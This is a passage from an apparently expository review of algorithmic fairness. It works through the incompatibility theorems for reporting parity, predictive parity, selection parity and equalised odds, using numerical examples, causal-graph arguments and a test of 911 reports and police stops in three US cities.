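In the first version, reporting parity still holds after pooling because t and f do not vary between contexts. Selection parity and predictive parity both fail because the pooled base rates differ (16% and 25%). The callers treat both groups alike, but a citywide audit of selection rates would suggest bias against the minority, whose members attract more reports. A citywide audit of hit rates would suggest bias against the majority, because a larger share of the reports about them are unfounded.

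In the second version, reporting parity fails as well. A group's overall f is the average of f across contexts, weighted by the share of its innocent members in each. About 86% of the majority's innocent people are in the first context, compared with 60% of the minority's. A larger share of the minority's innocent people therefore face the careless callers in the second context, and the overall rates are 11.4% for the majority and 14.0% for the minority. The same thing happens to t if it varies between contexts. Anyone who measures error rates for whole groups, as ProPublica did, could find such a gap even if people in the same circumstances face the same risk of error. Someone might still object to the gap because an innocent member of the minority is more likely to be reported, but it is caused by the difference between the two contexts, so changing how callers treat race would not remove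 it.

The pooled rates are equal if both groups are distributed across the contexts in the same proportions, whatever t and f are in each context. If t and f are the same in every context, equal overall base rates are enough.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a formula that separates the sources of such gaps. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, 1 and 2, it reduces to

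s₁ − s₂ = p₁(t₁ − t₂) + (1 − p₁)(f₁ − f₂) + (p₁ − p₂)(t₂ − f₂)

The first two terms come from unequal error rates and the third from unequal base rates. With the majority as group 1, only the third term is nonzero in the first version of the example. It equals −0.09 × 0.4 = −0.036, which is the whole gap between 0.164 and 0.200. In the second version, the gap is −0.054, of which −0.022 comes from the false-report rates and −0.032 from the base rates.

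They also derive a limit on how informative a decision can be. The difference t − f, which measures how well reports separate offenders from innocent people, can be at most the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps, all divided by the gap in base rates. The callers in the first version reach this limit, since 0.036/0.09 = 0.4. With a nine-point gap in base rates, any callers who separate offenders from innocent people this well must have a selection-rate gap and a larger error-rate gap that add up to at least 0.036.

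### Equal selection as a policy target

The same arithmetic creates a problem for policies that aim at selection parity, which is popular because it can be checked without knowing who is guilty. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, describe its use in the Netherlands. When an organisation uses profiling to preselect people for investigation, the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for comparing a group's share of those selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this comparison is equivalent to selection parity.

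They also confirm the earlier result that a process with equal error rates achieves selection parity only if base rates are equal or the selection is no better than random. Their example is a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers would repay on time. If the bank selects 30% of both good and bad risks, selection and error rates are equal across the groups, but the selection is no better than random. If it selects 70% of the good risks and 30% of the bad ones, error rates are still equal, but it accepts 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it accepts 30% of each group and still selects 70% of the good risks, it has to accept 10% of the bad risks among experienced workers and 26% among young workers.

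In the two-context example, suppose a city required callers to report 16.4% of each group, with t staying at 0.5. Callers would have to report only 5.2% of innocent people in the minority, about half the rate for innocent people in the majority. Callers who had been treating people in the same circumstances alike would have to start taking race into account. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates are equal before enforcing selection parity, but this is hard to do for reports because offence status is usually unobserved.

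### A proof from a graph

The conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive meaning also has a short graphical proof, which Baer and colleagues take from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. It uses an undirected graph whose variables are group, report and offence status. Two variables with no edge between them are independent once the third is known.

1. Equal error rates make group independent of report once offence status is known, so there is no edge between group and report.
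2. Equal predictive meaning makes group independent of offence status once the report is known, so there is no edge between group and offence status.
3. Group now has no edges at all. No path connects it to offence status, so the two are independent, which means that base rates are equal.

The proof, like the intersection property described earlier, requires every combination of the three variables to have a positive probability. Perfect reporting violates this condition, which is the same perfect-prediction exception as before. "Equal predictive meaning" here refers to the strict form of predictive parity.

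Within a context, the same argument shows that, if every combination is possible, reporting parity and strict predictive parity can both hold only if the missing link holds. Han and colleagues use the link as a sufficient condition, but outside the degenerate cases it is also necessary. So if two groups offend at different rates in the same circumstances, even perfectly even-handed callers will violate predictive parity there.

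Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, argues from causal diagrams that no process can generate data satisfying any two of equalised odds, predictive parity and selection parity. His paper swaps the formulas for equalised odds and predictive parity, but this does not affect the conclusion, which covers both. He considers only cases in which group and outcome are correlated. The missing link rules out this correlation within each context, so his argument does not apply to the lemma.

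Baer and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion from the theorem that equalised odds is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion" in most applications, because the features used in a prediction usually come before the outcome. Whether someone repays a loan depends on their credit rating and on chance. Knowing that they repaid therefore does not reveal their credit rating, and a prediction based on the rating will still be associated with race among people who repaid.

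Their objection is much weaker for reports. Baer and colleagues accept that equalised odds makes sense when the evidence is a consequence of the outcome. In their example, an advertiser looking for programmers checks whether a user has visited Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers. Gender may affect who becomes a programmer, but programmers of either gender are equally likely to visit the site. They think such cases are rare, since most predictions are about the future. A caller, however, responds to something that has already happened, so the report is a consequence of offence status. COMPAS predicts future behaviour, which is a reason to think equal error rates are a more natural standard for callers than for risk scores.

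They warn that equalised odds fails even in their favourable example if the advertiser observes only who clicks on the advertisement and not who is a programmer. An audit of callers that uses arrests or convictions as a stand-in for guilt could fail in the same way.

### Counterfactual fairness

Reporting parity, as Han and colleagues define it, asks whether changing a person's race would change the chance of a report. It resembles counterfactual fairness, which requires an algorithm to make the same prediction about a person as it would have made if they had belonged to a different group. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, and find that the answer depends on the causal graph. They work through three cases:

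- Measurement error: race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits it. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to selection parity.
- Selection on the label: laboratory records exist only for people who had a test, and both illness and social class make a test more likely. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalised odds.
- Selection on the predictors: a bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers, and the choice depends on their finances and their group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration.

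To test this, they took a standard income data set, added a simulated protected attribute and introduced each kind of bias in turn. They then measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from satisfying each criterion.

| Bias in the data | Gap in selection rates | Gap in equalised odds | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
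| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the predictor satisfies the expected criterion almost exactly and violates the other two, but under the lemma all three hold together. The impossibility theorems apply to all three cases because group and recorded label are associated in each. Within a context in the policing graph, group and offence status are not associated.

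The measurement-error case is the closest to policing, and its results depend heavily on the choice of label. In that graph, race has no effect on committing crimes, so true base rates are equal. A counterfactually fair predictor uses nothing that race affects, so it is independent of the pair (race, true offending). By the lemma's reasoning, it then satisfies all three criteria when judged against true offending. The violations in the first row come from judging it against recorded crime. The choice of label also matters for COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such tools predict future arrest, so the rates of 51% and 39% reflect both people's conduct and whatever else leads to an arrest. Chouldechova's identity holds for any label, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from conduct.

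Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations of the kind that Baer and colleagues consider unusual. This assumption changes some of the reverse implications. Equal base rates and selection parity do not generally imply reporting parity, but in every counterexample, extra reports of offenders exactly offset missing reports of innocent people. Under faithfulness, selection parity within a context implies that there is no arrow from group to report, so reporting parity follows.

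The faithfulness assumption is less safe when someone has a reason to make the totals match, as an agency with a selection-parity target would. It also does not rule out proportional over-reporting, because it concerns independence across all values of the report, and proportional over-reporting equalises hit rates only among reported people.

### Making base rates equal

Han and colleagues obtain equal base rates by assumption. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, obtain them by design. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule while knowing that an algorithm will judge them on imperfect evidence. Compliance has a private cost c, which varies from person to person. A favourable decision is worth r, which the institution controls and which the paper calls the stakes. A person complies if

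c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the probabilities of a favourable decision for people who comply and people who don't. The base rate is the share of the group whose cost is below this threshold, so the institution can change it.

The institution first adds randomness to its decisions until both groups have the same error rates, which it can do without knowing the base rates. It then sets different stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Equal error rates and predictive parity both hold in the resulting equilibrium.

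Suppose, as in their first example, that costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If TPR − FPR is 0.5 and the stakes are 2 for everyone, the threshold is 1, and 84% of the first group comply but only 50% of the second. Raising the second group's stakes to 4 raises its threshold to 2, so 84% of its members comply too.

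The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if, at every cost level, a larger share of one group than of the other faces a cost above that level. With equal stakes, both criteria can hold without discouraging compliance only if equal shares of the two groups comply at some threshold of zero or more.

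In policing, the method would mean harsher penalties for reported members of one racial group, which few people would call fair. Penn and Patty present it as a demonstration of what is possible, not as a recommendation. The method also requires people to anticipate the decision, so it cannot equalise behaviour that has already happened, such as the offences on a criminal record.

In their model, the incentive to obey the law depends on t − f, which is how much more likely offenders are than innocent people to be reported. If callers distinguish the guilty from the innocent less well in one group, its members have less reason to comply and may offend more often than members of the other group in the same circumstances. A failure of reporting parity could then cause the missing link to fail, but Han and colleagues' graph has no arrow for this effect.

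### How many equalities are enough

The impossibility theorems concern fairness criteria that cannot all hold at once. Matsui Smola and Smola instead ask whether satisfying every criterion on a list is enough to show that an algorithm treats two groups alike. They prove that no finite list is enough if the data can take infinitely many values.

The proof represents each group's data as a vector with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion requires the difference between the two groups' vectors to be zero in one direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so the groups can still differ in the others, and a further criterion along the remaining difference will fail. Unlike the classical theorems, this one holds even if base rates are equal.

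The impossibility doesn't apply to the lemma within a single context because offence status and report have only four combinations of values. When the data can take only d values, d − 1 suitable criteria are enough to show that two groups have the same distribution. Here d is 4, so equality of p, t and f is enough. But this covers only offence status and report, so callers might still describe suspects of one race as more dangerous, or ring sooner about them, without changing any of the rates in the table.

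The theorem applies to context. Han and colleagues represent context as a list of real numbers and define reporting parity as an equality for every possible value. But an auditor can check only finitely many districts or income bands, and rates that match on average across a band can still differ within it. How much this matters depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a well-chosen list of criteria leaves less undetected as it grows. When they compared the recorded features of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria.

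## The assumption that group and offence are independent within a context

The proof requires group and offence to be independent within a context, and Han and colleagues support this assumption with an argument instead of data. They define context as a person's social and economic circumstances, along with "all other conditions" that could push someone towards crime. If nothing else leads people to offend, then among people in the same context, offenders are equally common in every group.

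If context includes everything that leads people to offend, only chance remains, and group and offence are independent within a context almost by definition. But no data set records all of those circumstances. Han and colleagues treat context as only partly observed, and in their city data it is a police precinct. The assumption can be false within a precinct even if it is plausible for the full set of circumstances.

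Someone can doubt that group and offence are independent within a context without believing that race causes crime. The assumption also fails if something outside the recorded context affects offending and is more common in one group, or if the way incidents enter the data depends on both group and guilt.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, call an assumption of the same form "We're All Equal". Under this assumption, people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label, whatever their group. They assume it holds in an unobservable fair world, and work out how biased data collection distorts it. Han and colleagues assume it holds for actual incidents in American cities, which is a stronger claim.

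### An unmeasured cause

Suppose the records for one neighbourhood leave out whether people have recently lost a job. The person is an offender in half of the incidents concerning someone who has lost a job and in a tenth of the others, regardless of race. If a quarter of the first group's incidents and half of the second group's concern someone who has lost a job, the base rates are 20% and 30%. The ten-point gap is the difference in how common job loss is (25 points) multiplied by its effect on offending (40 points). An unmeasured factor creates no such gap if it is equally common in both groups or has no effect on offending.

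If callers report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people in both groups, reporting parity holds, but the lemma's conclusions fail.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Selection rate | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Hit rate | 0.556 | 0.682 |
| Odds of guilt before a report | 0.25 | 0.429 |
| Odds of guilt after a report | 1.25 | 2.143 |

Under reporting parity, a report multiplies both groups' odds of offence by the same factor, t/f, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The second group's odds are 1.71 times the first group's both before and after a report, and more accurate callers would not change this. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the hit rates are 95.7% and 97.5%, which look almost equal, but the odds still differ by a factor of 1.71.

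An auditor who sees only the reports cannot tell this case from one in which callers treat the groups differently. Suppose the base rate were 20% in both groups, and callers reported 75% of the second group's offenders and 8.75% of its innocent people. The second group's selection rate would again be 0.22 and its hit rate 0.682. An auditor who assumes that group and offence are independent within a context must conclude that callers are much better at spotting offenders in the second group, while one who rejects that assumption can conclude that callers are even-handed and the groups' circumstances differ.

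The auditor can also make the opposite error. With base rates of 20% and 30%, callers might report half of the first group's offenders and 10% of its innocent people, but a third of the second group's offenders and 11.4% of its innocent people. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.18 and a hit rate of 0.556. If group and offence were independent within the context, equality in both rates would imply reporting parity. An auditor who assumed this independence would therefore clear callers who overlook two-thirds of one group's offenders and only half of the other's.

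### How incidents enter the pool

Han and colleagues begin with incidents that demand police attention. This pool includes all actual offences by definition. It includes an innocent person only if something about the situation seems to call for attention, such as a misunderstanding or behaviour that looks suspicious. If people are quicker to suspect innocent members of one group, the pool will contain more of them.

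Suppose two groups in the same context each have 10,000 people, 5% of whom are offenders. Every offender enters the pool, as do 10% of innocent people in the first group and 20% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in the population | 500 | 500 |
| Innocent people in the population | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Offenders in the pool | 500 | 500 |
| Innocent people in the pool | 950 | 1,900 |
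| Base rate in the population | 5% | 5% |
| Base rate in the pool | 34% | 21% |

Group and offence are independent in the population but not in the pool. Both group and offence status affect who enters the pool, so studying only the pool can make the two dependent, just as studying only reported people can. People can be in the pool because they offended or because someone wrongly suspected them. Members of the second group are wrongly suspected more often, so being in the pool is weaker evidence that they offended.

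Favier and colleagues prove that, in general, selection multiplies a group's odds of offending by the rate at which offenders enter, divided by the rate at which innocent people enter. Here the population odds are 1 to 19, and the multiplier is 10 for the first group and 5 for the second. The odds after selection are therefore 10 to 19 and 5 to 19, or 34% and 21%.

They also show that if "We're All Equal" originally held and entry into the data depends only on group and label, the ratio between the groups' odds of a favourable label is the same for every set of features. In one of their invented data sets, women's odds are two-thirds of men's among people with a master's degree and among people with a doctorate, so this kind of selection could have produced the data. In another, the odds are equal for people with a doctorate but differ by a factor of four for people with a master's, so it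 could not have. An auditor could check whether the ratio is constant across police precincts, but would need to know who was guilty.

Selection is not always harmful. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, list three situations in which it leaves this kind of independence intact:

- The data cover everyone, as a census does.
- Inclusion does not depend on the relevant variables, as in a random sample.
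- Inclusion does depend on them, but the effects balance exactly.

Their main example is a data set of law students, which fails all three because grades affect who applies to law school. For the pool of incidents, exact balance means that the multiplier is the same in both groups, and nothing about suspicion makes that likely. If half of the second group's offenders and 5% of its innocent people entered, its multiplier would be 10, and the base rate in the pool would be 34% for both groups.

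Selection can also make a group look more criminal than it is. Favier and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The tax administration chose families to audit using a model whose data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues consider it plausible that citizens were more likely to report a non-Dutch person than a Dutch one for the same offence. If so, non-Dutch offenders entered the data at a higher rate, which raised their group's apparent base rate.

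The choice of pool also affects which premise of the lemma fails. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 people, callers report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people in the pool. They report 250 offenders in each group, along with 95 innocent people in the first and 190 in the second. Within the pool, reporting parity holds and the missing link fails. If the analysis instead starts from all residents, the base rate is 5% in both groups, so the missing link holds, but reporting parity fails because f is 1% in the first group and 2% in the second. The hit rates are 72% and 57% either way. An analysis limited to the pool would find no disparity in the callers' reporting rates, although an innocent resident in the second group is twice as likely to be reported.

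### Context that race has shaped

The causal graph has an arrow from context to group. This makes sense for incidents, since the neighbourhood where something happens affects the likely race of the person involved. Over a lifetime, group also affects context, because discrimination in housing and employment affects where members of a minority live and what they earn. Holding neighbourhood and income fixed then excludes one of the ways race affects reports.

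Whether to leave out that route depends on what the comparison is for. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the choice into a formal step. They distinguish three ways in which race can be linked to a decision or prediction:

- Directly, when the decision responds to race itself.
- Indirectly, through things that race affects, such as education.
- Spuriously, through things that are associated with race but not caused by it, such as age.

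Their next step comes from US discrimination law, which may allow an employer to use a characteristic associated with race if the business needs it. For each route, someone must decide whether it counts as a "business necessity". If it does not, race must have no effect on the prediction along that route. If it does, race's effect on the prediction along that route must equal its effect on the actual outcome. Allowing no route leads to selection parity, and allowing every route leads to predictive parity, so they treat the two criteria as ends of a spectrum.

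They illustrate this with the COMPAS data from Broward County and a hypothetical court. The court accepts differences due to age and sex, but not differences due to race itself or to criminal record and current charge, which they think bias in policing may have affected. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much of the gap between non-white and white defendants comes through each route.

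| Route | Gap in actual reoffending | Gap in the company's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Through record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The predictions fail the court's test on the first two routes. Plečko and Bareinboim built an adjusted predictor that had no statistically significant effect along either route. In a further experiment, they varied which routes were acceptable. The predictor that allowed none was closest to selection parity, and the one that allowed all but the direct route was closest to predictive parity.

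The first row also gives a rough test of this assumption for a different outcome. The estimated average difference in reoffending between white and non-white defendants with the same age, sex, record and charge is −0.1 points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points either way. Opposite gaps in different contexts could cancel out in this average. The estimate also depends on holding criminal record fixed, and race may have affected that record. Leaving the record out of the context would bring back much of the 5.1-point gap.

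Comparing groups within a context does not count differences that arise through that context as unfair. This suits Han and colleagues, who want to separate bias among callers from bias among the police, since neither is responsible for where people live, but it is unsuitable for explaining why one group attracts more reports overall. Which differences count as unfair also depends on how the variables are classified. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of something that race does not affect, which is hard to defend where housing discrimination has influenced where people live.

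In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use an example from college admissions to show how fine these distinctions can become. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect both the student's preparation for college and score on an admissions test. A college might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but reject the part that reflects access to test coaching. They also warn against designing policies to satisfy the causal definitions of fairness they study. If a college values both academic preparation and diversity, such a policy almost always admits a class that is worse on both counts than some other policy would admit.

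Conditioning on a context that race has shaped can create a link between group and offence. Suppose 20% of each group has an addiction that nobody records. People with the addiction offend at a rate of 30% and others at 5%, regardless of race or income, so both groups have a base rate of 10%. In the majority, 10% of people without the addiction and 50% of people with it have a low income. Discrimination raises both figures by 30 percentage points in the minority.

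| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a low income | 18% | 48% |
| Base rate, low income | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Base rate, higher income | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Base rate, everyone | 10% | 10% |

Discrimination and addiction can both cause low income. Among people with low incomes, members of the majority are more likely to have an addiction, and therefore to offend, because they do not face the discrimination. The assumption holds when the context leaves out income and fails when it includes income, so recording more circumstances does not always make it safer.

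### The dispute over race as a cause

The graph represents the missing link by having no arrow from race to offending. Some scholars deny that race can have causal arrows at all. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that only things someone could manipulate can be causes, which seems to rule out race. *Causal agnosticism about race* notes that much of the later debate comes from this argument, although Holland did not specify what being manipulable means.

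Even if Holland is right and there is no arrow from race to offending, the independence assumption still needs defending, because an unmeasured cause could link the two, as in the job-loss example. The lemma requires offenders to be equally common in each group within a context. The dispute over Holland's view matters more for deciding what a comparison "in the same context" compares.

One reply to Holland is to study perceived race. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that change the name on a job application or hide the applicant's appearance. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race. It treats an intervention on race as a whole as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible although nobody could carry out all of them together.

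If group means perceived race, it is easier to accept that no arrow runs from group to offence, because how a caller perceives a person cannot change what the person has already done. But an arrow could run from offence to perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceptions of race and of other traits influence each other. Suppose 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority members in the same context include 200 offenders each, and callers mistake a tenth of the majority offenders for members of the minority. Offenders then make up 20% of each actual group, but 18.4% of people perceived as majority and 21.6% of those perceived as minority, so offence is independent of actual race but not of perceived race.

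Other replies concern what a racial category is. Leavitt describes two influential positions that both assume that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow see race as a "bundle of sticks", such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the effect of one trait at a time. Kohler-Hausmann argues that these traits together make up the category, so a comparison that holds every other trait equal is no longer about race. She concludes that the counterfactual model is the wrong tool for detecting discrimination.

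Leavitt rejects the shared assumption because membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, which stays the same when someone moves to another neighbourhood. He also allows comparisons that hold some associated traits equal and let others vary. Reporting parity within a precinct is one of these, because it holds place equal and lets any trait outside the recorded context vary.

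*On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022), a conference abstract, also defends causal effects of race from a social constructionist position. It argues that one can coherently ask what would have happened if someone's race had been different, without treating race as biological. Such effects are indirectly useful to policy because they are a starting point for finding the mechanisms that produce a disparity, and policy can then change those mechanisms.

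Fawkes and colleagues are more cautious. They are willing to treat a child's sex as if it were randomly assigned, but not race, because race at birth is associated with a family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the graph only moves the problem back a generation. They leave open whether an analysis should correct for these differences, since the answer depends on what one takes race to be. The assumption that group and offence are independent within a context raises the same question. Counting a family's history as part of context makes the assumption more plausible, but also removes more of what many people mean by racial disadvantage.

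### Overlap and the choice of proxies

We can compare how callers treat two groups within a context only if it contains members of both, a requirement called overlap. Defining contexts by more circumstances usually makes it more plausible that group and offence are independent within each one, but it also leaves fewer incidents in each, which makes overlap harder to satisfy. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person define more than a million possible contexts.

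Contexts with few incidents often lack overlap, meaning that they contain members of only one group. Suppose a tenth of the incidents in an area concern members of the majority, spread at random across the contexts. On average, 12% of contexts with 20 incidents will contain no majority member, as will 35% of those with ten and 59% of those with five. In practice the percentages are higher, because many of the circumstances that would make the independence plausible, such as income and neighbourhood, are associated with race.

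The people who remain comparable may also be unusual. In Leavitt's example of arrests in Brownsville, a white person arrested there is not typical of white arrestees, yet a comparison within the neighbourhood depends on such people. An experimenter can solve this by writing résumés or case files with any combination of race and other traits, but police records contain only the combinations that occurred.

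The fullest possible context is of little use. In the limiting case, context would determine whether each person offends, so every context would contain only offenders or only innocent people. Group and offence would then automatically be independent within a context, because offence status would not vary there. But predictive parity would be trivial, since the hit rate would be 1 or 0 whatever callers did.

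Following earlier research on police stops, Han and colleagues use police precincts as a proxy for context. They argue that a precinct is often fairly uniform socially and economically, and that the same officers patrol all of it. Only the first reason supports the independence assumption. Having the same officers makes it easier to compare how the police treat people, but it has no bearing on whether offenders are equally common in both groups.

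New York has only 77 precincts, and New Orleans has only eight police districts. Areas this large give good overlap between groups, but they mix different circumstances. If a precinct contained both of the neighbourhoods described at the start, its base rates would be 26% for the minority and 14% for the majority, even though group and offence were independent within each neighbourhood.

To check for this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents and are the smallest units for which the US Census Bureau publishes a full range of demographic statistics. They report that the results were "qualitatively unchanged" and that this gave them enough confidence in precincts as a proxy.

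If differences between neighbourhoods within a precinct had produced the results, using smaller areas should have weakened or reversed them, so the check helps rule out that error. However, neither version of the data records offence status, so the check concerns only police action after a report and cannot show that base rates are equal in either kind of area. Any bias in who enters the pool would affect both versions. Smaller areas also give less overlap between groups in a segregated city, so the comparison relies more on mixed blocks, which may not resemble the others.

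Neither proxy contains information about the individual. In the COMPAS data, age and sex alone accounted for 3.2 points of the gap in reoffending between white and non-white defendants. Two people on the same block can differ in age, sex, employment and family circumstances, and dividing the city into smaller areas would not remove those differences.

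## From reports to police action: the test and its use in three US cities

Han and colleagues cannot measure reporting parity directly, because nobody records which reported people were guilty. But the lemma implies that if callers and police both treat the groups alike, reported people in each group must be equally likely to face police action. An auditor can check that without knowing who was guilty. Han and colleagues turned this into a test and applied it to records of 911 calls and police stops.

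### From two parities to one observable rate

The police stage adds two rates to the true-report rate t and the false-report rate f. For one group in one context, let a₁ be the probability that the police stop and act against a reported offender, and a₀ the same probability for a reported innocent person. "Action" means the outcome the analyst chooses to study, such as handcuffing or arrest. A reported person whom the police never stop counts as no action. Parity in police action holds when a₁ and a₀ are each equal across groups within every context.

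In the preprint, an offender's overall chance of facing police action is the reporting rate multiplied by the rate at which police act on reports. If callers report half of one group's offenders and the police act against 30% of those, the overall chance is 15%. With parity at both stages, offenders have the same overall chance in every group, and innocent people also have the same chance in every group. But equal overall chances don't imply parity at each stage. If callers report 30% of another group's offenders and the police act against half of those, the overall chance is also 15%, because opposite biases at the two stages can cancel out.

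Neither a₁ nor a₀ is observable, because both depend on offence status. What an analyst might observe is q, the rate of police action among all reported people in a group. It is an average of the two action rates, weighted by ξ (the Greek letter xi), the share of reported people who are innocent. Since ξ is one minus the hit rate v,

q = ξa₀ + (1 − ξ)a₁

In the running example, the hit rate is 0.556, so ξ is 0.444. If the police act against 10% of reported innocent people and 30% of reported offenders, q is 0.211.

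By the lemma, reporting parity makes ξ the same in both groups. Parity in police action makes a₀ and a₁ the same too, and q must then be equal. Han and colleagues define the gap as

Δ(u) = q(majority) − q(minority)

for each context u. A negative value means that reported members of the minority face police action more often. If Δ(u) is not zero, reporting parity and parity in police action cannot both hold in that context.

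The test's conclusion depends on the assumption that even-handed reporting produces equal hit rates. In the earlier example of unrecorded job loss, callers were even-handed but the hit rates were 0.556 and 0.682. If even-handed police then act against 10% of innocent people and 30% of offenders, q is 0.211 in the first group and 0.236 in the second. The test would wrongly indicate that callers or police treated the groups differently.

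### What a gap is made of

Substituting the formula for q into the definition of Δ and rearranging gives three terms, here with "maj" and "min" for the two groups:

Δ = ξ_maj(a₀_maj − a₀_min) + (1 − ξ_maj)(a₁_maj − a₁_min) + (a₁_min − a₀_min)(ξ_min − ξ_maj)

The first term comes from how the police treat innocent people who are reported, the second from how they treat offenders who are reported, and the third from a difference in who gets reported. Han and colleagues look for settings where most of these terms disappear. At airport security almost everyone is innocent, so ξ is close to 1 for both groups and only the first term matters. In their scenario of AI-based policing, ξ is close to 0 and only the second term matters.

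In everyday policing, ξ is not close to 0 or 1, because callers report many offenders and many innocent people. All three terms can then be sizeable. Han and colleagues assume that two of them are zero and attribute the gap to the third.

| Case | Assumed equal across groups | What Δ reduces to | Meaning of a positive Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ξ and a₁ | ξ(a₀_maj − a₀_min) | Police act more often against reported innocent people in the majority |
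| 2 | ξ and a₀ | (1 − ξ)(a₁_maj − a₁_min) | Police act more often against reported offenders in the majority |
| 3 | a₀ and a₁ | (a₁ − a₀)(ξ_min − ξ_maj) | Reported members of the minority are more often innocent |

Case 3 can produce a misleading gap. Suppose the police act against 10% of reported innocent people and 30% of reported offenders in both groups, but 40% of reported majority members are innocent, compared with 60% of reported minority members. The table below shows the results for 1,000 reported people in each group. Its last column shows a different police force, which acts against 20% of innocent people and 25% of offenders in the minority.

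| | Majority | Minority, same police treatment | Minority, different police treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported innocent people | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Reported offenders | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Actions against innocent people | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Actions against offenders | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| Rate of police action (q) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Δ | | +0.04 | 0 |

When the police treat both groups the same, Δ is +0.04 because reports about the minority are less often justified. An auditor could mistake this gap for police bias against the majority. When the police treat the groups differently, Δ is zero because the three terms of the formula, −0.04, +0.03 and +0.01, cancel. Both stages are still unequal, and an innocent member of the minority is twice as likely to face action after a report as an innocent member of the majority. An auditor who finds no gap therefore cannot conclude that either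 stage is fair.

Case 3 also requires the police to tell offenders from innocent people at least some of the time. If a₁ equals a₀, the last term is zero however callers behave. The better the police distinguish the two groups, the more a difference in reporting affects Δ.

Han and colleagues describe a positive gap in case 3 as bias against the minority in reporting, and in their account of New Orleans they call it over-reporting. But a higher ξ for the minority can also result from under-reporting its offenders. Suppose the base rate is 20% in both groups, and callers report half of the majority's offenders and 8.3% of its innocent people, so that 40% of those reported are innocent. The minority's ξ would be 60% if callers reported half of its offenders and 18.8% of its innocent people. It would also be 60% if they reported 8.3% of its innocent people, as for the majority, but only 22%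 of its offenders. In the second case, callers don't over-report the minority, but they overlook its offenders and perhaps neglect those offenders' victims.

Cases 1 and 2 assume "unbiased" reporting, but this means only equal ξ, which is weaker than reporting parity. Proportional over-reporting satisfies it and adds nothing to Δ. If callers report one group's offenders and innocent people at 1.6 times the other group's rates, and the police then treat reported members of both groups alike, members of the first group face 1.6 times as much police action per incident, yet Δ is zero. The test can detect only reporting disparities that change the mix of guilty and innocent people among the reported.

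### The three cities

The conference paper covers New York and New Orleans, and an appendix to the preprint adds Seattle. In each city, Han and colleagues treated white people as the majority and compared them separately with Black people and Hispanic people. They matched police stops to the 911 calls that led to them and calculated Δ for each police precinct or district, which they used as a proxy for context.

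| | New York | New Orleans | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018–2020 | 2014–2020 | 2015–2019 |
| Areas | 77 precincts | 8 districts | 5 districts |
| 911 calls | 19,509,773 | 2,160,679 | 722,863 |
| Stops | 34,009 | 349,942 | 29,743 |
| Stops that followed a call | 21,130 | 134,746 | 16,414 |
| Share of calls that led to a stop | 0.11% | 6.24% | 2.27% |
| Share of stops that followed a call | 62.1% | 38.5% | 55.2% |
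| Sign of most significant gaps | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Groups with more police action | Black and Hispanic | White | Black and Hispanic |

In New York, Han and colleagues studied the use of force, which they graded by level, as the economist Roland Fryer had done in a 2019 study of police force. An incident counted as police action at a given threshold, such as handcuffing, if the highest level of force officers used was at or above that threshold. In Seattle, the outcomes were frisks and arrests. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each Δ and counted the gap as significant if the interval excluded zero.

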